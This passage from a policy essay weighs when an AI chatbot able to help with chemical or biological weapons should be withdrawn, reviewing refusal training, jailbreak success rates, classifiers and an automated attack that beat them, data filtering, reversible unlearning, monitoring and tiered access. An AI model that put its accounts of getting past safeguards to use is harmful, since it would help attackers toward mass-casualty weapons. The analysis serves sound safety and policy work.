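In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which changes health officials should watch for. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without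 the details that would let others repeat the work.

The panel changed its mind in March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing more about the results. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and knowing the mutations could improve monitoring of wild viruses. There was also no workable system for giving the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared that year.

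This case favours access more clearly than the hydrogen bomb case, because experts weighed the benefits against the risks and chose publication. But six panel members opposed publishing one of the papers, and flu researchers paused similar experiments for about a year while governments worked out stricter oversight. Being unable to share the details selectively also matters less for chatbots, because a company can give different users different answers.

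### The drug-discovery model

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described an experiment they had run for a conference on the security implications of new technology. They set their drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed roughly 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made or tested the new compounds.

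The researchers decided what to release themselves, without a ruling from a court or government panel. They published their experience in *Nature Machine Intelligence* but withheld the list of molecules. They wanted to warn other drug developers, many of whom had never considered that their software could be misused. They also suggested that developers could offer such models through a controlled interface instead of giving everyone the full software.

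The paper left out the data but still carried what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it told potential attackers as well as drug developers that such software could be misused. Publishing the warning without the data was probably the right choice, since other specialists could have discovered the same thing, and developers could not prepare for a danger they had never heard of.

### When teaching weapon-making is a crime

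American law does not generally forbid people to publish information about weapons. A 1999 law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute such information, only if the speaker intends the information to further a federal crime of violence or gives it to a particular person knowing that they intend to commit one. The law covers chemical and biological weapons, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

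The requirement of intent or knowledge protects chemistry teachers, journalists and novelists, and it helps the law comply with the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that people may advocate breaking the law unless they aim to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Detailed instructions can receive less protection than advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let a murder victim's family proceed with a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, mainly because the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals.

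Section 842(p) would rarely apply to an AI company. A chatbot has no intent that a court could examine, and its developer normally does not want anyone to build a weapon. The developer also seldom knows what a particular user plans, although that could change if its staff read an alarming conversation and left the account open. Supporters of access can fairly say that Congress chose to punish people with criminal purposes and not to restrict the information itself. Critics can answer that Congress had human teachers in mind in 1999, and that a chatbot could give private lessons to millions of strangers.

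### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

If AI output counts as speech under the First Amendment, an American government would normally need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule to ban it because of its content. Preventing mass killing is clearly a compelling reason, but it would be much harder to show that withdrawing an entire chatbot was a narrow measure if blocking some subjects would work. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance, the same label Florida wants a court to apply to the sale of ChatGPT.

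One argument for protecting chatbot answers as speech is that developers, like editors, express their own judgement when they decide how a model should answer. The other is that users might have a right to receive information even if the machine that produces it has no rights, since the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive foreign political propaganda. The argument against protection is that nobody chooses or even reads most of a chatbot's sentences before the user does, which makes an answer more like the behaviour of a product than the expression of an opinion.

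The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

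The First Amendment also restricts only the government, so a company that withdraws its own model, or trains it to refuse questions about nerve agents, does not violate anyone's constitutional rights.

### Does a chatbot add anything to public facts?

The main reply to the argument for access is that a chatbot does more than a library, because it assembles and explains scattered facts and helps with troubleshooting. The government similarly argued in the *Progressive* case that public facts could become dangerous once somebody put them together. Anthropic goes further, saying its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". It has also pointed out that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits make materials easier to obtain, which would make knowledge a larger part of the remaining barrier.

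The Decoder calls it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or make existing information easier to find. Studies of uplift have found large gains for novices working at a computer but no clear gain in the laboratory. The fact that information is already public is therefore a good defence of an answer that repeats a textbook, but a poor defence of one that diagnoses why a particular attempt failed.

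If a chatbot tells people nothing useful that they could not easily find elsewhere, vaccine researchers lose little when it refuses to help them, but if it greatly speeds up their work, it could speed up an attacker's work too. Supporters of access can still reasonably argue that honest researchers far outnumber attackers and can make better use of the help because they have laboratories and colleagues. But they must then give up the claim that the chatbot makes no difference.

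### Access for some, and exceptions to openness

Another reply is that researchers can keep access even if the general public does not. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that an assistant open to everyone should not have to meet the same standard as a platform for verified life scientists. If companies can check users reliably, restrictions would do much less harm to professional research. Students, amateurs and scientists without a recognised institution would still lose some access, as would doctors who need an answer before their account is approved.

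Openness in science has also long had exceptions. In 1940, American physicists agreed to hold back papers on uranium fission to avoid helping Germany. In 2013, researchers in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin against it was available. Supporters of access therefore cannot claim that science requires publishing everything. But the California researchers withheld only the sequence and kept publishing on botulism, so their case is a better precedent for blocking particular answers than for withdrawing a general-purpose system.

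## Can the guidance be blocked while the system stays available?

Companies can block most requests for weapons guidance while the rest of the product keeps working, but they cannot reliably stop every attacker. The best safeguards now take experts hours to bypass, compared with minutes for earlier ones, but people have bypassed every safeguard tested so far. The argument for withdrawal depends on how serious these failures are, because it assumes that providers cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level while the product stays on sale.

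### Trained refusals

A new model learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and at that stage it may continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. The developer then trains it on example conversations in which the assistant helps with some requests and declines others. Next, human reviewers, or a second AI system using written principles, compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The Frontier Model Forum also describes adversarial training, in which developers collect inputs that got harmful answers from the model and train it to refuse them.

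Refusals cost almost nothing to run because they need no extra software. Their main side effect is that the model also turns away some harmless questions. Their main weakness is that the training changes the model's behavior without removing the underlying information, so an unusual input can still bring out the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on a version of Anthropic's Claude protected only by its trained refusals, and 86 percent succeeded. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. Refusals are still useful against people who ask openly and then give up, but GAO's investigators showed in 2026 that refusals do not stop a persistent user.

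### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets the system to answer one forbidden question or a few similar ones. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a forbidden field, so the user can keep coming back for help.

Making a weapon raises many questions, some of which come up only after a step fails. Suppose a project needs answers to 50 forbidden questions, and each requires a separate narrow jailbreak with an independent 5 percent chance that the company notices and closes the account. The attacker has only about an 8 percent chance of getting all 50 answers before a ban (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Someone with a universal jailbreak that the company's filters miss takes that risk only once, when finding it.

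A jailbreak that works on only a few questions can still be serious, because an expert who lacks one piece of information needs only one answer. A count of successful jailbreaks is therefore hard to interpret unless testers also report how many questions each one works on and how good the answers are.

The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but they had become much harder to find. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. Seven hours of expert work would deter most novices, but it is a small obstacle for an organised group. And if somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can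 use it too, at least until the company blocks it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. It states that some models now surpass PhD-level experts on certain tests of biological and chemical misuse, and that the safeguards on these models "can be consistently circumvented". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff of several AI developers. Its view is compatible with the more encouraging one, because an attacker with enough time can still get past a safeguard that takes 40 times as long to defeat.

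### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A classifier is separate from the main model, so it can block an answer that the main model would otherwise give. Sharma and colleagues began with a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. A language model then generated examples of permitted and forbidden prompts and answers in many languages and styles. The researchers used these examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier checks the text as the main model writes it and can stop the answer partway. A provider can also add or replace a classifier without retraining the main model, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 shutdown.

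With both classifiers running, the success rate of the machine-written jailbreaks fell from 86 to 4.4 percent. The system refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary users' requests and added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a newer version that runs a light check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computing. This version needed far less computing than the earlier one and refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

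People are more inventive than a program that writes jailbreaks, so Anthropic also had people attack each version.

| Version | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people got past all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
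| Newer version, reported in January 2026 | About 1,700 hours | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |

The public demonstration is especially relevant because its questions concerned chemical weapons, on which there is little other evidence. But in February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The attack triggered the classifiers many times before it succeeded, so the researchers recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns across requests as well as judging each exchange individually.

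The provider partly controls how many harmless requests a classifier blocks. The classifier scores each exchange, and the provider sets the score at which the system blocks it. A lower cut-off stops more attackers but also more honest users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. But most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so the average can be low even though biologists were blocked almost completely.

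Classifiers also cost money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that its classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. OpenAI said in 2025 that safety checks across all subjects had used up to 16 percent of its computing in some launches. A competitor can save money by not using classifiers, so regulators who want to rely on them have a reason to require them by law.

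### Filtering the training data

Refusals and classifiers restrict access to knowledge the model already has, while filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring it. The developer runs keyword searches and classifiers over the collected training text, removes documents about subjects such as weapon production, and trains the model on the rest.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained some models on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computing. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, which is an important limitation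 for a chatbot with internet search, because it may find the documents its developer left out of training.

Anthropic's filtering experiment, from August 2025, had a smaller effect. The company reported a 33 percent reduction in harmful capability, measured by how far the model scored above random guessing. On multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25 percent, the model's accuracy fell from about 34 percent to about 31 percent. This shows that the method can work, but a drop of three percentage points would do little to reassure a regulator.

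Filtering training data also removes knowledge about vaccines and disease, because the same papers are often useful for both weapons and medicine. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may still infer dangerous facts by combining harmless ones. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from a model whose weights are public.

Filtering training data can make a future withdrawal less likely, but it does little for a product already on sale. If testers find that a chatbot can give too much information about nerve agents, fixing it by filtering would mean training a new model, which can take months, so filtering can't replace a withdrawal.

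### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning could in principle repair a finished model. The developer gathers text about the dangerous subject and text about other subjects, then adjusts the model's parameters until it does badly on the dangerous text and as well as before on the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used this method to cut a small model's score on weapons-related biology questions from 64 to 31 percent, not far above guessing. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one point.

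Models often regain knowledge after unlearning. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people can sometimes reverse unlearning with modest effort, and a model may reconstruct what it lost from related subjects. This suggests that many unlearning methods hide knowledge more than they destroy it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to solve this problem during training. Their method steers knowledge of a chosen subject into particular parameters, which the developer can then delete. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as with the method of Li and colleagues. But Shilov's team tested their method on a very small model and used general biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, so it is unclear how well it would work on a commercial chatbot.

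The Frontier Model Forum also lists the more radical proposal of teaching models convincing but false instructions for making weapons. An attacker would waste time on them, but an honest toxicologist could also receive a false answer and, without a refusal, have no warning that it was wrong.

### Monitoring, bans and reports to the authorities

Account monitoring tracks a user's activity over days or weeks. Software records which accounts set off the classifiers and looks for unusual patterns, and staff investigate the most worrying cases. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to respond to a suspected violation with a warning, slower or more limited access, a suspension or a permanent ban. A company can also report a user to the police.

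Monitoring can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any single question, and it makes failed attempts risky for the attacker. Its main weakness is that it often works too late. OpenAI found hundreds of people asking about poisons and biological weapons, but some had already received answers. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of attackers monitoring catches, and the companies can't count the ones they miss.

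Banning a user also does little by itself. The operator behind the chikungunya research returned to Claude within days, and a banned user can try a competitor. A report to the authorities could do more, because the police can search a home or ask a supplier about an order. But most people who ask alarming questions are not planning an attack, and if a company reported every flagged user, the few serious cases would be hard to find among reports about students and novelists. It would be more reasonable to report a user only after a specialist has read the conversations and found signs of both intent and preparation.

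The other drawback is reduced privacy. Many businesses use AI services under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store their conversations. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic explains that this conflicts with its need to detect misuse. For example, some attackers steal business customers' login details, which is hard for the company to notice unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

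Anthropic's proposed solution keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. The company planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026, and to give eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. Classifiers can screen an exchange as it happens without storing it, but investigators can't review it later unless it was stored. The company apparently accepted weaker monitoring of those customers in return for privacy.

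### Fable and Mythos: one model, two levels of access

Tiered access gives different users different safeguards. An applicant tells the provider who they are, where they work and what they want to do. The provider checks these claims and, if satisfied, loosens the classifiers for that account. Everyone else gets the stricter classifiers.

Anthropic sells its most capable model as two products, Fable and Mythos, which cost the same (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for Mythos. The first Mythos 5 customers, in June 2026, were a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Anthropic later opened a verification programme for the life sciences.

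Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains why the company wanted two versions. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The public product, Fable, therefore contains a model that its developer considers dangerous in the hands of a novice. If Fable's safeguards failed completely, a user would have roughly what a Mythos customer has, without passing any check.

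Mythos lets approved laboratories do some of the virology and toxicology that Fable 5's filters still blocked after the August update. Verification also means that the most capable help goes mostly to people who already have skills and equipment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an exercise from the system card for the 5.2 models. Of the 16 participants who worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos, as did 14 of the 16 who worked on a problem about rare earths. These are the participants' own estimates, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos seems to save experts a lot of time but does not yet give them plans that would work. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but doubted that this kind of testing would detect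 a sudden jump in ability in advance.

An approved user may also have bad intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. Someone in his position would have passed most checks of identity and employment. There is little public evidence on how well AI companies' vetting detects impostors, let alone insiders. Monitoring accounts after approval is therefore as important as the original check.

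### Using several safeguards together

Companies combine these measures because each one misses some attacks. If trained refusals, a classifier and account monitoring each missed 10 percent of attacks, and their failures were independent, 1 attack in 1,000 would get past all three (0.1³ = 0.001). The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of layering and stresses that the safeguards should fail for different reasons.

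In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent. A refusal and a classifier both respond to the text of a conversation, so an input that misleads the model may also mislead the classifier. If every attack that beat the refusals also beat the classifier, the classifier would add no protection, and 1 attack in 100 would get through instead of 1 in 1,000. An identity check depends on different information, so it probably adds more protection than a second text filter. The best test of a product is therefore an attack on the complete system, including the people who review suspicious accounts.

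### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, judged that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026). Amodei wrote in an essay, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers.

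The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also announced a training delay, which is separate from the release pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows users' intentions and human values. The release pause concerns filters against misuse and has no fixed end date.

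The pause is good evidence for part of the argument for withdrawal, because it delayed some of the company's product launches. If a developer that has worked on classifiers for years does not trust them with its next models, a regulator has reason to doubt assurances from companies that have done less. But Amodei did not single out biology in explaining the decision, and the weakness may have been mainly in the filters against hacking. The pause also did not affect existing products. Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November, stayed on sale, so Anthropic evidently thought its filters were adequate for that model.

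A company's account of its own caution also warrants some scepticism, because announcing that a future product needs stronger safeguards advertises how capable it is. Nolan notes that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent after the essay appeared. Outside scrutiny would make the judgement easier to trust. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, so it is well placed to assess whether the improved filters justify ending the pause.

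Delaying a model's release is much less disruptive than withdrawing it, since nobody depends on it yet. But if inadequate filters are a good reason not to release a model, finding out a week after release that its filters are inadequate is a reason to consider suspending it, unless the company can fix them quickly or block the dangerous subjects in the meantime.

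## What finding should trigger a withdrawal?

The most defensible trigger is a finding that a model makes people substantially more able to build biological or chemical weapons and that its safeguards fail in realistic tests. A single harmful answer does not justify withdrawing a whole product, though a harmful answer to a plain request justifies a short deadline for fixing the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, but none now clearly promises to withdraw a released model that reaches one.

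| Trigger | What it would remove | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful answer | Nearly every capable chatbot | Help that a user pieces together from harmless-looking answers |
| A harmful answer to a plain request | Products that anyone could misuse without effort | Products that a widely shared jailbreak defeats |
| Uplift above a set level | The models that help people most, possibly including well-protected ones | Help for experts, and effects too rare for a study to detect |
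| Uplift above a set level, plus failed safeguards | Capable models with weak protection | Less capable models, and harm that occurs before the tests finish |

### Harmful answers

Withdrawing a product after any harmful answer would remove almost every product, since persistent testers have got past the safeguards of all the major chatbots. Reflection reports that its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests of all kinds, the highest rate among the leading open-weight models. Beam still fails to refuse or redirect about one request in nine, so this rule would have required its withdrawal as soon as it was released, even though most of the novices who used it to plan a biological attack scored zero.

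Companies could also exploit the rule by paying testers to attack a competitor's chatbot until it gave one bad answer. Developers would probably protect themselves by blocking whole subjects, as Anthropic did with almost all of biology when it launched Fable 5. Verifying a bad answer would be fairly simple, since it takes only a transcript and a specialist who can judge it. But a transcript containing accurate weapons guidance is dangerous, so a government laboratory would have to keep it and publish only the verdict.

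Counting only answers to plain requests is a more sensible standard, because a product would not be withdrawn when only a persistent expert can defeat its safeguards. The main gap in this standard is that it excludes jailbreaks, even though copying one from the internet takes little more skill than asking plainly.

A developer could pass a plain-request test by training its model to refuse the exact wording of known questions, so testers would have to keep their questions secret and replace them regularly. They would also have to ask each one many times, because a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of plain requests, testers who make 50 independent attempts would have about a 61 percent chance of missing the fault (0.99⁵⁰). They would need about 300 attempts to cut that chance to 5 percent.

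Outside testing of this kind already exists. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 prompts that specialists wrote. The prompts cover subjects that SecureBio thinks models should refuse to discuss, subjects they should discuss only with verified researchers, and biology they should discuss with anyone. SecureBio publishes the scores but not the answers, so readers can see how a model performed without seeing dangerous information.

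Most scores stayed level between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to answering about 57 percent. That change helped honest users, but a similar jump in answers to dangerous prompts would invalidate a pass from the previous month. Testing would therefore have to continue while the product was on sale.

### Uplift above a set level

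An uplift trigger is based on what people can do with a model, so alarming text that helps nobody would not set it off. The test result depends heavily on whether researchers leave the model's safeguards on. If they turn them off, a company could have to withdraw a well-protected product because of abilities the public can't use. Testing with safeguards on measures the product as sold, but a jailbreak published the next day could make the result obsolete.

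The July 2026 paper by Gupta and colleagues, whose planning study found material uplift only for radiological weapons, describes a detailed method for such a test. Researchers define a non-expert, an attack and a material improvement before collecting data.

Gupta and colleagues limit the biology and chemistry tests to people with a little college training, because complete beginners could not act on the instructions and people with more training may not need them. Each plan must cover every stage from obtaining materials to releasing the weapon and avoiding detection.

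Specialists then review each plan four to six times, scoring its stages for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Uplift counts as material only if AI clearly improves the same score both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. The significance test corrects for testing many scores at once, which reduces the risk that one passes by luck.

Three supporting tests check whether the model's teaching reached expert level in at least 10 percent of plans, whether it gave specific technical instructions in more than 70 percent, and whether the plans looked at least as likely to succeed as real plots have been. The model exceeded the first two thresholds for all four weapon types, so those tests did little to distinguish the radiological result from the others.

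The comparison with real plots is more informative, but it depends on a debatable choice. Gupta and colleagues took their levels from a database of past incidents. Of 387 chemical plots, 11 (about 3 percent) caused at least 100 casualties. None of the 89 biological plots did, so the researchers set the biological level at 4 percent, based on four cases with at least 10 casualties.

On average, the technical specialists gave the AI-assisted biological plans a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties, while the specialists in terrorism and security gave them 19.6 percent. The method uses the lower figure, which kept biology below the threshold. Averaging the two would have given about 11 percent, well above the threshold. The main test would still have found no material uplift in biology, but a regulator who adopted the method should settle such choices before a company with money at stake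 can dispute them.

A company could most easily pass an uplift test by running a small one, because a study with few participants will usually find no significant effect. If withdrawal required a significant result, a model that doubled the odds of success would have had a nearly two-in-three chance of staying on the market after the laboratory trial with 153 novices. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to show that uplift is probably below the set level.

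Uplift studies reveal little dangerous detail if researchers use harmless laboratory tasks and publish only the scores. A government institute could run them, but they are slow and expensive. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants. By the time a study of that size ends, the company may have replaced the model.

### The levels developers use now

Developers already set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with a basic technical background, and CB-2 concerns the development of new weapons.

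The policy limits CB-2 to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. To qualify, the model must also be able to replace a leading specialist, one of perhaps only hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Graders in one exercise estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures, asked what higher number would have changed the decision. The policy gives no such number because Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify which test results should count.

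A company can also rewrite its own threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, notes that CB-2 previously concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic replaced that wording in May 2026 and called the change a clarification. When it launched Mythos 5 two weeks later, Anthropic described its decision on CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 might therefore have crossed the threshold under the old wording. Sellers should not be able to change a withdrawal threshold shortly before a launch, although the new definition may well describe the danger better.

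The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. A model is "High" if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that the company treated the product as High when it launched in July 2025 and therefore activated the associated safeguards.

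Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". According to Gupta and colleagues, it considers attackers with limited or medium resources and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gupta and colleagues compared five companies' frameworks and found that only Amazon's threshold explicitly required that a model help people produce and use such weapons reliably. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which may partly explain why their method tests reliability.

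The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 compares a model with a world where the best AI available is from 2023. This prevents a developer from calling its model harmless merely because a competitor already sells an equally dangerous one. But it measures how much risk AI has added since 2023, not how much withdrawing one product would remove.

### Would reaching a threshold lead to withdrawal?

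In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger safeguards and neither those nor adequate temporary measures were possible, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one. The model could return once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic expected such withdrawals to be rare, because it could usually block certain answers or use a weaker model for some subjects in the meantime.

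The current policy contains no such promise. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It commits to delaying deployment only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only under certain conditions concerning competitors. At CB-1 it promises safeguards, including classifiers at least as robust as its original ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, lists these safeguards among the commitments that apply whatever competitors do.

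Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument against relying on one company's promise, but it supports a legal rule that applies to every company. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks mainly cover what must happen before release, and neither contains a promise as explicit as Anthropic's old one.

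### Requiring both uplift and failed safeguards

If withdrawal required both uplift and failed safeguards, a product like Fable could stay on sale only as long as its safeguards kept the public from using the model's dangerous abilities. An open-weight model with the same abilities would be much harder to keep on the market, since users can remove its safeguards.

The rule should define failure without requiring perfection. A regulator could define it as a universal jailbreak that skilled testers find within a fixed number of hours and the provider doesn't fix within a fixed number of days. With a one-hour limit, the model that the UK AI Security Institute's experts jailbroke in about 10 minutes would have been at risk of withdrawal, but the later model that took them more than seven hours would not. Specialists can judge the model's answers in a secure setting, and testers can publish how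 long an attack took without revealing how it worked.

The same rule would cover a harmful answer to a plain request. The provider would have a few days to block that answer, and missing the deadline would count as a safeguard failure.

A developer could delay a withdrawal under the combined rule by disputing the uplift, since a new study could take months. If the developer has already judged that its model has reached a threshold, as Anthropic has for Opus 5.5, a regulator could save that time by accepting the judgement and testing only the safeguards. But developers would then have a reason to rate their models' risk lower. There is no evidence that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in 2025 to avoid a rule, but the threat of withdrawal would make developers more tempted to do so.

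Outsiders would therefore need to check the ratings, which is difficult now. MCNAIR independently reviewed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 and noted that the decision depended on labor-intensive tests. An outside group can't easily repeat those tests, so a regulator would need access to the unpublished results and to the model without its safeguards.

### A worked example

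A simple formula roughly estimates how much harm a withdrawal would prevent. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

expected harm averted per year = attempts × baseline chance of success × (uplift factor − 1) × share of users with no substitute × harm per success

The uplift factor is the chance of success with the AI system divided by the chance without it, so a factor of 1 means no help. "Users" here means people attempting an attack. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success without the system. The system doubles that chance, half the attackers have no equally good substitute, and a successful attack kills 1,000,000 people:

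10 × 0.001 × (2 − 1) × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 deaths averted per year

This is an average over a very long period, because withdrawal would prevent only about one successful attack every 200 years. If the uplift factor were 1.1 instead of 2, the average would fall to 500 deaths a year. The table shows how the average changes with the uplift factor and the availability of substitutes.

| Uplift factor | 10% have no substitute | 50% have no substitute | 100% have no substitute |
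|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1.4 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The highest figure is 100 times the lowest, though none of the values is absurd. If every attacker could switch to an equally helpful model, withdrawing one product would prevent nothing, however large its uplift. A rule that removed all similar products at once would move the result towards the right-hand column.

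The uplift factor for a whole attack can also be much larger than the factor for a single task. An attacker who must complete five independent steps, with a 25 percent chance at each, has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of success. If AI raised the chance at every step to 35 percent, a factor of 1.4, the chance for the whole attack would rise to about 0.5 percent, a factor of more than 5. If half the attackers had no substitute for the AI, withdrawal would then prevent about 22,000 deaths a year, but it would prevent none if one step remained impossible even with AI.

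The historical record does little to narrow down the baseline chance. None of the 89 biological plots in the database used by Gupta and colleagues caused as many as 100 casualties. Even if those plots were a fair sample, that record would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 3 percent for attacks of that size, which are far smaller than the one in the example.

### Adding what users would lose

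The deaths averted by a withdrawal have to outweigh the benefits that honest users lose. Suppose that doctors and researchers use the system to save 3,000 lives a year, again an invented figure, and could still save half of them with other tools. After a withdrawal, they would save 1,500 fewer lives a year. Withdrawal would be worthwhile at an uplift factor of 2, where it would avert 5,000 deaths a year, but not at a factor of 1.1, where it would avert 500. The break-even factor is 1.3.

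Attackers may find substitutes more easily than honest users do. An attacker can use any model that answers, including an unlicensed copy, while a hospital may need months to approve a new supplier. If only 10 percent of attackers had no substitute, then even with an uplift factor of 2, withdrawal would avert 1,000 deaths but lead to 1,500 others. Users would mostly lose time and money rather than lives, so a real assessment would also have to put a monetary value on preventing a death, as governments do when they judge road-safety rules.

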